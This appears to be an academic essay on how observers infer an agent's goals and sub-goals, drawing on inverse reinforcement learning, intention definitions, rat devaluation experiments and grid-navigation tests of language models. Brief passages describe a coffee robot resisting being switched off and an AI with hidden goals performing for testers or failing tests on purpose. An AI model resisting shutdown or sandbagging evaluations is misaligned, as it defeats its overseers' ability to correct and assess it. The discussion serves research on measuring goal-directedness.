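An observer has even more freedom if the agent may be irrational. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine the case where the observer does not know how rational the agent is.

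One formal model represents an agent as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule that picks one action for each situation. The pair fits an agent with policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

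Smith's policy, for example, is to choose a till without sweets when he can, and otherwise to buy the chocolate that gives him hives. The ordinary account is that he wants to avoid hives but is weak-willed. Three other accounts fit his policy perfectly:

- Smith is fully rational. His reward function gives 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so he wants to avoid sweets at one till and buy them at the other.
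- Smith is anti-rational and always picks the action with the lowest reward. His reward function gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else.
- Smith's planner ignores rewards. He would follow the same policy whatever he wanted, so perhaps he wants nothing.

An observer can also reverse the ordinary account of Smith's behaviour. If a planner p and a reward function R produce Smith's policy, so do −p and −R, where −p is a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. On this reading, Smith wants hives but plans so badly that he usually avoids them.

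Simplicity does not rule out such accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose that the shortest program for Smith's policy is 1,000 bits long. No account that fits the policy can be much shorter, because a program that produces the planner and the reward function can produce the policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. Each of the three odd accounts consists of the policy and a few extra bits, so it might take 1,010 bits. The ordinary account also has to specify how strongly chocolate tempts Smith, how this varies with his mood and how much he minds hives. If that takes another 300 bits, the ordinary account is 1,300 bits long. Its upside-down version is only slightly longer, because it adds two minus signs.

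Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd accounts are close to the minimum length, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the ordinary account is longer, partly because people's judgements of rationality vary. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's choices, the respondents disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This evidence is suggestive at best, but the point about minus signs does not depend on it, so an observer still cannot tell from simplicity alone whether Smith wants to avoid hives or to get them.

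The means-end condition does better, because it excludes the anti-rational Smith and the Smith whose planner ignores rewards. If a state regularly makes Smith avoid hives, neither an interpretationist nor a functionalist would call it a desire for hives. But the condition excludes these two Smiths by definition, not because of anything an observer has seen. It does not exclude the fully rational Smith, who wants chocolate at one till and not at the other. His fury with himself afterwards does not settle the matter, because the reward function could also give 1 to being furious.

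An observer can prefer the ordinary account only by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what mistakes people make. For example, the observer might assume that anger at oneself is usually a sign of regret. Lewis's principle of charity supplies other assumptions, since it requires the observer to consider which basic values could have led to Smith's desires, given his life. Because people often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share such assumptions.

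### Deciding beforehand what may count

One way to block the trivial utility function is to say in advance which features of an outcome may matter. Suppose the robot can move between two squares or stay where it is, and cares only about its position. Each step that ends on the left square is worth *a*, and each step that ends on the right square is worth *b*. Pacing for ten steps is then worth 5*a* + 5*b*, while ending every step on the left is worth 10*a* and ending every step on the right is worth 10*b*. The total for pacing is halfway between the other two, so ending every step on the better square is worth more unless *a* = *b*. If *a* = *b*, every sequence is equally good, and the goal does not explain why the robot paces.

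This restriction would be too strict for some agents. A sentry may walk back and forth between two gates because he does not want either to go unwatched for long. He cares about how long ago he last looked at each gate, which his present position does not reveal. Dancers care about the movements themselves. The observer therefore needs a reason for excluding a feature, and a good one is that the agent cannot keep track of it. If the robot has no memory, it cannot register whether it has completed the favoured history, so the supposed goal could not guide its steps. The sentry's goal can guide his steps because he remembers when he was last at each gate.

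### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that a goal has to help predict what a system does. They turn it into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π*</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log π*(D | Pa<sub>D</sub>) − log(1/n<sub>D</sub>) ) ].

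Here D is a decision, Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information the agent can use to make it, and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options. The candidates π* are hypothetical agents, at least one for each achievable level of success at U. Each is as random as possible at its level, so it builds in no assumption about the real agent except how well that agent pursues U. The first logarithm measures how well a candidate predicts the agent's decisions, and the second measures how well random guessing would do. E<sub>π</sub> averages the difference over the real agent's behaviour, and the maximum selects the candidate that predicts best.

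Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best candidate also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so MEG is about 0.19. MEG would be 0.69, the maximum, for a mouse that always goes to the cheese, and 0 for one that moves at random.

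A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever an agent does worse than chance. That would be a normative assumption too, since the observer would be treating regular failure as aversion rather than incompetence.

The pacing robot's score depends heavily on which goals are considered. Suppose it chooses at each of ten steps whether to stay or cross to the other square, and always crosses. If the goal may concern its own actions, MEG is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9, which is the maximum. If the goal assigns a fixed value to each square, MEG is 0. Valuing one square more would improve predictions of steps onto that square but worsen predictions of steps onto the other by a larger amount, so no such goal predicts better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving the system's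 own actions out of the variables, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. The observer still has to choose the variables, and a low score may mean only that he left out the one that matters to the agent.

A high MEG score can mislead as well. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one side, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by adding squares that counted as the goal. An optimal agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching it was weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as though it wanted only those. MEG also can't be used to tell a final end from a sub-goal when an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, since the agent's score for that state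 is at least as high as its score for the outcome.

### Changing the environment

An observer who can alter an agent's surroundings may be able to tell apart goals that fit the same behaviour. Economists call the problem of telling them apart identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat 2026) describes it as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations.

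In an example from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), an agent always takes a shortest route through a maze to a square *x*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square *y* on the way. By moving the walls, the experimenter discovers that the agent goes to *y* instead if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

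No experiment can remove all the ambiguity about an agent's rewards. The scale for rewards is as arbitrary as the scale for utilities, and an agent that found all squares equally rewarding might do anything. Amin and Singh do not require a method to resolve these two ambiguities, but they prove that an experimenter who can design any environment can resolve the rest.

In the first stage of their procedure, the experimenter groups the squares in pairs and lets the agent choose one from each, which halves the number of candidates for the best square. She repeats this until one is left, then finds the worst square in the same way. In the second stage, she offers the agent a choice, for each remaining square, between staying there and taking a gamble between the best square and the worst. By adjusting the odds, she halves the range of possible values each time, and she can do this for every square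 at once. With 100 squares, seven environments are enough to find the best, seven to find the worst, and seven more to fix every other value to within 1 per cent of the full range. The number of environments grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of squares and ε is the margin of error. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, so that the result can be applied to new ones.

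The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that its rewards stay the same in every environment. The optimality assumption is essential because an anti-rational agent with the opposite rewards would make the same choices in all 21 environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think the assumptions behind such results are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

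Modest changes to an agent's environment can still rule out some explanations of its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate grids of various sizes, one move at a time. They reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the starting point and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A fixed list of moves would lead the agent into the walls of a mirrored grid, so these results favour the explanation that it is trying to reach the goal square.

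### When behaviour cannot settle the next choice

Even if an agent is rational and the observer knows its goal, its behaviour in new surroundings also depends on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that maximises expected utility and has learned the true effects of its decisions in one environment. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Doctors then start giving patients a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a certain level. Two models of how the treatments work fit all the existing data, but they imply different rates of success once patients take the drug:

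| | Success so far | With the drug, on the first model | With the drug, on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The system will keep preferring B if its beliefs match the first model, but will switch to A if they match the second. It has the same goal in both cases, yet an observer with only the existing data cannot tell which it will do.

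Only 40 per cent of the patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, so the data do not show what would happen to the rest. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients had it, and that A would help 40 of those 90 and B would help 70. Whatever happened to the other ten, A would help between 40 and 50 patients in total, and B between 70 and 80. The observer could then be sure that the system would not choose A.

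Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in this way, and show that data from more environments can narrow the possibilities. They also prove that the observer can't rule out any choice if the system knows that something has changed but not how. The same is true if the system's goal has no known connection to the one the observer has measured. An experiment that tests an agent's goal therefore also tests its beliefs, as Davidson would have expected.

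### What comes from the observer and what from the agent

The observer decides which features of outcomes may count, which goals to compare and how much error to forgive. Someone else might reasonably decide differently, and no further choices by the agent would settle all such disagreements. But once these decisions are made, the observer has no say in how well a goal fits the agent's behaviour. For example, if only the values of the two squares may count, the pacing robot cannot score more than 0.

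The agent's own contribution is what it can keep track of and how it responds to changes. Suppose an observer thinks the sentry wants to keep both gates watched. He can predict that the sentry will stop walking to the north gate if builders brick it up, and will go to the south gate early if there is a noise there. A robot that had been following the same path might keep walking up to the new wall. The observer could invent a utility function that made this the best action, but only after seeing it, whereas he could state the sentry's goal before the builders arrived.

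The consistency condition is empty if it requires only that some goal fit what an agent has already done. It has content if it also requires that the agent could keep track of the goal, and that an observer could use the goal to predict what the agent does in situations the observer did not use to choose it. Ruth does not meet this stronger condition in the week when her conduct had no pattern. A utility function that assigned 1 to exactly what she did on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday would not help an observer predict what she would do on Friday.

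## Tests of whether a sub-goal serves a further aim

An observer who thinks that someone wants one thing for the sake of another can predict what that person would do if the connection broke. Suppose Daniel visits his rich great-aunt Edith every Sunday, and his cousins suspect that he is after her money. If they are right, any of these changes should put an end to the visits:

- Edith gives him the money now, so that he has it whether he visits or not.
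- Daniel takes a vow of poverty and no longer wants the money.
- Edith signs everything over to a cats' home, so visiting her can no longer make him rich.

The visits are the same in all three cases, with the same drive and the same stories from Edith. An agent that pursues X only for the sake of Y should stop pursuing X when it will get Y anyway, when it no longer wants Y, or when X no longer leads to Y. AlphaZero passes a test of this kind when it gives up its queen to win the game.

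The prediction depends on Daniel knowing about the change and finding the visits at least slightly inconvenient. If Edith lived next door and he had nothing else to do on Sundays, he might keep dropping in even though he gained nothing by it. A single test can also mislead. If Daniel stops coming after Edith gives everything to the cats, he may simply be hurt. If she had given the money to him instead, he would have no such reason to stop, so the cousins would have a much better case if he would stop then too.

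### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking what an agent would do if it were going to get a certain outcome anyway. They mean the intention *with which* someone acts, which covers sub-goals as well as final ends. They build the definition in three steps.

In the first step, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that it too were guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Ward and colleagues give no numbers, but we can suppose that the payout is worth 50 to Bob, the loss of the garage −20, and his guilt about the car −5.

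| | Burn the garage | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 | 0 |
| Bob gets the payout either way | 25 | 50 |
| Alice loses her car either way | 25 | −5 |

If Bob were going to get the payout anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the payout. If Alice were going to lose her car anyway, Bob would still prefer to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car. This doesn't make him innocent, because lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the nearly certain side effects of what someone sets out to do. Someone who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance indirectly intends to kill the passengers.

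The second step deals with agents who have several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her, and wants the tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Suppose that each of the three benefits is worth 4 and the donation costs 5. She wouldn't donate for one benefit alone, but all three make donating worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate, and on the first definition she intends none of them. If she were guaranteed any two, keeping her money would be worth 8, so she would not donate. The revised definition therefore counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that passes the test together, as long as no smaller set within it passes. Alice then intends all three benefits but not the newsletter,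 because any set that passes with the newsletter would also pass without it.

This rule can leave out a minor reason. Suppose helping people and impressing her friends are worth 5 each to Alice, the tax deduction is worth 1, and the donation costs 7. Donating is then worth a net 4, but if she were guaranteed either large benefit whether or not she donated, she would rather keep her money. The tax deduction never belongs to a smallest set that passes, so the definition excludes it along with the newsletter, even though Alice is glad to have it. That seems acceptable if the aim is to find what made the difference, since she would have donated without the deduction.

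The third step allows for chance. A spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal doesn't get through, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to sail into the mines, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he did. The final definition therefore guarantees an outcome only in certain circumstances, and again looks for the smallest set that passes. In symbols, an agent following policy π intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

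EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with the outcomes Y guaranteed in W),

and no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies this condition. The utilities and probabilities are the agent's own. Louis, for example, is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he had no idea who it was.

A robot that fetches coffee illustrates how the definition identifies sub-goals. The robot gets beans, operates the espresso machine, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If someone else were certain to supply the beans, the robot could skip that step and do just as well, so it intends to get the beans. If nobody were going to switch it off, it would not need to resist, so it also intends to avoid being switched off. The alternative policy used for comparison must differ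 from the robot's actual policy only by leaving out the step in question, since a supply of beans would not help a robot that stayed on its charger.

Ward and colleagues conclude that their definition satisfies means-end consistency, because an agent that intends a result also intends the necessary steps towards it. But the definition applies only to what agents do. The man with a toothache who has no desire to see a dentist takes no step towards a cure, so he performs no action whose intention we could examine. We can therefore use the definition to identify the sub-goals of an agent that takes the means to its ends, but not to detect when an agent fails to take them.

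### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Because observers rarely know an agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, in which the observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions give the same results under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, which means it maximises expected utility under every change the observer might make to its surroundings. It must also abandon its original policy as soon as an alternative is equally good. Without the second assumption, an agent might carry on with a step that had become pointless but did not lower its expected utility, as Daniel might if Edith lived next door.

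The proof also covers only a single decision. Choosing a whole policy can count as one decision, so the result applies to a robot that settles on a plan for making coffee and sticks to it, but not to Hortense, who makes one decision on Monday and another on Tuesday with different goals. Ward and colleagues leave the case of several decisions to later work.

Researchers have applied the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level as before. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, which had trained with coins in many places, did not head for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it.

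They also try the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. When a user described what might be a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. This suggests its first answer was meant to get him medical help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but carried on if he said "apple".

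The test gave a misleading result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach him to make explosives, since it refused once he already had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that mentioning C-4 may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added remark did more than guarantee that the user had the knowledge. Edith would have the same problem if she accused Daniel of greed when announcing her gift, because the insult itself might stop him from visiting.

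### Cohen and Levesque's rule for dropping a goal

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a rule for when an agent may drop a goal. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, used it to analyse intention as a kind of commitment. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the rule with an explicit place for the agent's reason. An agent has a persistent goal *p*, for a reason *q*, if:

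- it believes that *p* is not yet true;
- it wants *p* to become true;
- it goes on wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false.

We make *p* a sub-goal by having the agent's commitment to *p* depend on *q*, the fact that the agent has some higher goal. For example, suppose a woman takes Portuguese lessons because her firm is sending her to Lisbon. She stays committed to learning Portuguese until she has learned it, decides that she never will, or no longer has the goal of preparing for Lisbon.

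This rule is weaker than the counterfactual test because it specifies how long she must keep the goal but not when she must drop it. Levesque and colleagues assume that a rational agent gives up a goal it believes it has achieved or cannot achieve. But if only her reason for the goal is gone, their definition permits her to stop without requiring it. If the firm cancels the Lisbon posting and she keeps going to class out of habit, she does not break the rule, though Ward and colleagues' test would show that she is no longer going for the sake of the posting.

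The rule also fails to cover one way a sub-goal can become pointless. Suppose she discovers that everyone in the Lisbon office speaks English and that Portuguese would be no use to her there. She still wants to prepare for Lisbon and could still learn the language, so under the rule she remains committed to learning it. The man who still wants to go to CoffeeWorld would also remain committed to his sub-goal. To fix this, we would have to include in *q* her belief that Portuguese would help.

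*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005) discusses objections by the computer scientist Munindar Singh to Cohen and Levesque's theory of intention. Cohen and Levesque had proved that, under certain conditions, whatever an agent persistently wants will eventually happen. Singh imagined wanting Helmut Kohl, the German politician, to be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never came to believe this was impossible, and was always right about whether it had happened, the theorem implied that Kohl would get there even if neither of them tried. A persistent desire is therefore not enough to show that an agent is pursuing something, and an observer also has to look at what the agent does about it.

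Another of Singh's objections concerns repeated actions. A farmer who has just planted alfalfa believes he has done so, and therefore cannot have a persistent goal of having done it, even if he wants to plant it again next season. Creel's solution is to include the expected result in the intention, so that the farmer intends to plant alfalfa for next season's crop. The woman's next Portuguese lesson is likewise a new step because of what she expects to learn from it.

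### Rats and unwanted food

Psychologists can make a rat stop wanting a food more easily than Edith can make Daniel stop wanting money. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind without requiring a press. The rats got the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the second.

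Adams and Dickinson then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the others an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by injecting a rat with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill, after it has eaten. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

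Both groups acquired an aversion to the food, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so feeling ill cannot by itself explain why one group pressed less. The rats also could not have learned during the main test that pressing now produced something nasty, because no food came. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned about the food.

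Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, extended the method to a sequence of two steps. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for water, or to do so in the opposite order. In a single session, the rats earned sugar solution instead. Eight received lithium chloride injections immediately afterwards, and the other eight received them six hours later, which earlier work had shown was too late to put them off the sugar.

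The next day, the rats had 30 minutes with the chain and the lever but got nothing to drink. Those that had fallen ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less often than the others. But they performed the first action about as often as the others, although it was useless without the second. They had learned the order, since in the sugar session they had been most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first.

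A second experiment suggests why. All the rats had the injection straight after the sugar. Before the test, half tasted the sugar again and half had water. Those that tasted the sugar performed the first action less often than the others, but the two groups did not differ in how often they performed the second. Apparently a rat has to find out that it now dislikes the sugar before the dislike affects the action further from the reward. Balleine and colleagues attribute the change in the second action to a different process, in which things associated with a reward directly affect the actions closest to it.

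The second experiment makes it less likely that the first action had become a habit or that the rats wanted to do it for its own sake, though the first experiment alone might have suggested either. The rats in the first experiment had not yet learned that what they were working for had lost its value. They were like Daniel, who would keep visiting if he had not yet opened the letter about the cats' home.

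### Overtraining and habit

Some rats keep pressing a lever for food that they would refuse to eat. In a 1982 study, Adams gave one group of rats 100 rewarded presses and another 500, then made the food unpleasant. The rats with less training pressed less, but those with more training pressed as much as rats that still liked the food. Psychologists call the first group's behaviour goal-directed and the second group's a habit. On the usual account, seeing the lever makes a habitual rat press it without thinking of the food.

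The amount of practice alone does not determine whether behaviour becomes habitual or stays goal-directed. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone played. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less after acquiring an aversion to the pellets. In experiments where rats could press throughout a long session, however, about 360 rewarded presses could be enough to form a habit.

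Bouton and his colleagues suspected that the predictability of the food explained the difference. They trained two groups with the same number of rewarded presses, but every tone brought at least one pellet for the first group and only half the tones did for the second. Only the first group formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once they can be sure of the result. This explanation is incomplete, because rats formed a habit in both conditions when the cue was the appearance of the lever itself rather than a tone.

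Rats' sensitivity to a reward's loss of value also varies in other studies. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that had just had alcohol pressed less for it, even after at least 100 training sessions, though individual rats changed in different directions over time. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the box. The 13 rats were sensitive to the loss of value after one session but quickly became insensitive with more training.

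Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found an even odder pattern. Rats ate their fill of the training food for an hour, which made it less attractive, and then had a three-minute test without food. Rats with 2 or 8 sessions of training pressed the lever as much as usual. Rats with 16 sessions pressed less, but after 15 more sessions they no longer did. Long practice can hardly explain why rats with only two sessions kept pressing as usual. They may not yet have learned exactly which food the lever would bring.

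A habit also need not be permanent. Bouton reports that unexpected rewards or a move to a different box can make an animal's behaviour goal-directed again, so the rat has not forgotten that the lever produces food. The same rat may therefore press to get food in one box and out of habit in another. The devaluation test shows what controlled the rat's behaviour on a particular occasion, so finding out whether food was a stable further aim would require repeating the test in several places and at several times.

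### A key without a door

A key is a good sub-goal to test because its purpose is obvious. Arghal and colleagues instructed a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, to reach the goal square of a grid in as few steps as possible, and they added keys to some of the grids. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. A second kind had a key but no door. A third had two equally short paths to the goal, with an unnecessary key on one of them, and a fourth was identical except that it had no key.

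| | Key and door | Key, no door | Two paths, one with a key | Two paths, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs in which the model took the key | 100% | 17% | 67.3% | – |

Each condition had about 100 runs of at most 30 moves. When the key was necessary, 98.6 per cent of the model's moves on the way to the key were optimal, as were 99.2 per cent in each of the next two stages, to the door and then to the goal. Removing the door made the key useless, and the model then left it alone in 83 per cent of runs. This is good evidence that the model usually fetched the key to get past the door.

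The other 17 per cent of runs need a different explanation. 75 per cent of the non-optimal moves went towards the key, so the model was also drawn to the key in some runs where it never picked it up. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction to reach the goal quickly. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how keys and doors worked and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door. If the model read them hastily, it might have gone for the key without checking whether there was a door.

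The figure of 67.3 per cent is higher but is weaker evidence about whether the model wanted the key. A model with no preference might be expected to take each path about half the time, so the key does seem to have attracted this one. But the two paths were equally short, so the model gave up nothing by choosing the one with the key. Someone who walks home past a bakery because it smells nice may not be willing to go out of her way for it. The model reached the goal slightly less often when the key was there, but only by about four runs in 100, which could easily be chance.

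### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also looked for signs of a goal in the model's internal activity, using the ordinary grids without keys. They trained probes to classify each square as containing the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent on grids of 11 by 11. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, identified 39.1 per cent on the same grids. The better probe nearly always marked the goal square as the goal but often marked its neighbours too, so the resulting maps were blurred. Even on the largest grids, its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average.

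Such a map can help distinguish a poor navigator from one that is not trying to reach the goal, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's map. Arghal and colleagues found that 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

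The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. If the probe put the goal one square too far to the left, many wrong moves to the left would look right by accident. In nearly all conditions, the decoded maps also explained the model's moves less well than the real grid did, which we would not expect if they showed exactly what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues point out that choosing only the most likely position ignores the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps explained more of its moves than the real grid did, but adding candidates makes it easier for any move to count as right.

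They then tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity before it made the first. Their best decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activity before the model had reasoned about the grid, and 66.5 per cent from activity afterwards. For longer sequences, the earlier activity was more informative. The decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing (0.25<sup>5</sup>). But random guessing is a low standard, because a path across an open grid often includes several steps in the same direction. The maps also became less accurate after reasoning, falling from about 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's attention from the layout of the grid to its next move.

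To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a similar grid in which the goal or the starting point had moved. Replacing it in any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in every layer at once did. The second result is weak evidence, because replacing everything the model had computed about a grid is much like showing it a different grid. So the probes found information about the goal, but the experiments did not find a state that guided the model towards it. The experiments also don't explain the useless keys, because their grids had none. A researcher could look for a representation of the key and check whether removing the door weakens it.

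### Rival explanations

An agent that carries on with a pointless step may be acting from habit. Bouton's results suggest checking this by changing the surroundings, since rats that press a lever out of habit press it less in an unfamiliar box. If Edith moved to another town and Daniel looked up the new route and went there on Sunday as usual, habit would be a poor explanation.

Daniel may also not realise that he already has the money, for instance if Edith's lawyer explains the gift in a ten-page letter. Limited ability can also make an agent stop pursuing a goal it still has. In an example from Levesque and colleagues, one driver follows another until he knows his own way home. If his car breaks down and he pulls over, the driver in front may conclude that he now knows the way.

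For this reason, it helps to know how well an agent does when the step is necessary. GPT-OSS-20B was almost perfect when it needed the key, so it could clearly plan a route. It did much worse when Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the model came near them. It ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also retraced its steps for no reason. Whether either model picked up a useless key in one of those grids would be poor evidence about its goals.

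A sub-goal can also become an end in itself. Daniel may have started visiting for the money and grown fond of Edith, as Hubin's thirsty woman came to want to turn on taps. He would then keep visiting even when reminded that he had nothing to gain, and would accept some inconvenience to do it. The same two checks would work for the model. A reminder that the door is missing should stop it from fetching the key if it had overlooked this, but not if it wanted keys for their own sake. If it did want them for their own sake, it should also make longer detours for two keys than for one.

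An agent is hardest to test when it knows about the test. If Daniel suspects that Edith has only pretended to give her money to the cats to see whether he will still come, he has good reason to bring flowers. Arghal and colleagues note that an AI system with hidden goals could likewise behave as its testers hoped, or fail a test on purpose, if that served its goals. The tester cannot avoid this by keeping the change secret, because the agent has to know that Y is secure or worthless before it can respond. The agent must believe in the change without suspecting that it is a test. The best evidence may therefore come from changes that nobody arranged, such as a stock market crash that wipes out Edith's fortune.

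| Intervention | What each outcome supports | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee Y whether or not the agent does X | Stopping supports the view that X served Y. Carrying on suggests another aim, or that X is an end. | The guarantee may also change the agent's goals or beliefs, as in the C-4 case. An agent that carries on may not have understood the guarantee. |
| Make Y worthless to the agent | Stopping supports the view that X served Y. Carrying on suggests that Y no longer controls X. | Habit. The agent may not yet know that it dislikes Y, like the rats that had not tasted the sugar again. |
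| Break the link between X and Y | Stopping supports the view that the agent did X because it led to Y. Carrying on suggests habit or another aim. | The agent may have overlooked the change, like a model that does not check for a door. |
| Supply X for nothing | Going straight to the next step supports the view that X was a step in a plan. Collecting more of X suggests that X is an end. | The agent may be following a fixed routine or storing X for later. |
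| Repeat the test in new surroundings | Carrying on counts against habit. Stopping makes habit more likely. | The agent may be unable to do X in the new surroundings. |
| Remind the agent that X is useless, and raise its cost | Carrying on supports the view that X has become an end. Stopping suggests an oversight or a weak attraction. | The agent may not believe the reminder, or may take it as a hint about what the tester wants. |
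| Wait for a similar change that nobody arranged | The same response as in the test makes it less likely that the agent was performing for the tester. | The agent may suspect a test anyway, or the real change may differ in other ways. |

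## How consistent language models are in choice, effort and action

Edith would need many Sundays to find out what Daniel wants, but researchers can ask a language model thousands of times in a day which of two outcomes it prefers. Some have concluded from the answers that models have stable preferences. Others have since tested whether those preferences hold for new questions and affect the quality of a model's work, and whether a model keeps to one aim through a long task.

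### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made language models choose which of two described states of affairs they preferred, then assigned each outcome a utility. The method assumes that utilities vary at random from one choice to the next, so a model is more likely to pick the outcome with the higher utility when the average gap is wider. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1, the model should pick that outcome about 84 per cent of the time when the gap averages 1, and about 98 per cent of the time when it averages 2. According to Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences were transitive and stable across repeated questions, and that larger models had more coherent preferences.

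Ajayi and colleagues think this shows less than it seems to, because a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They test whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a new well for a village over a new library for a town should also prefer an even better well for the village.

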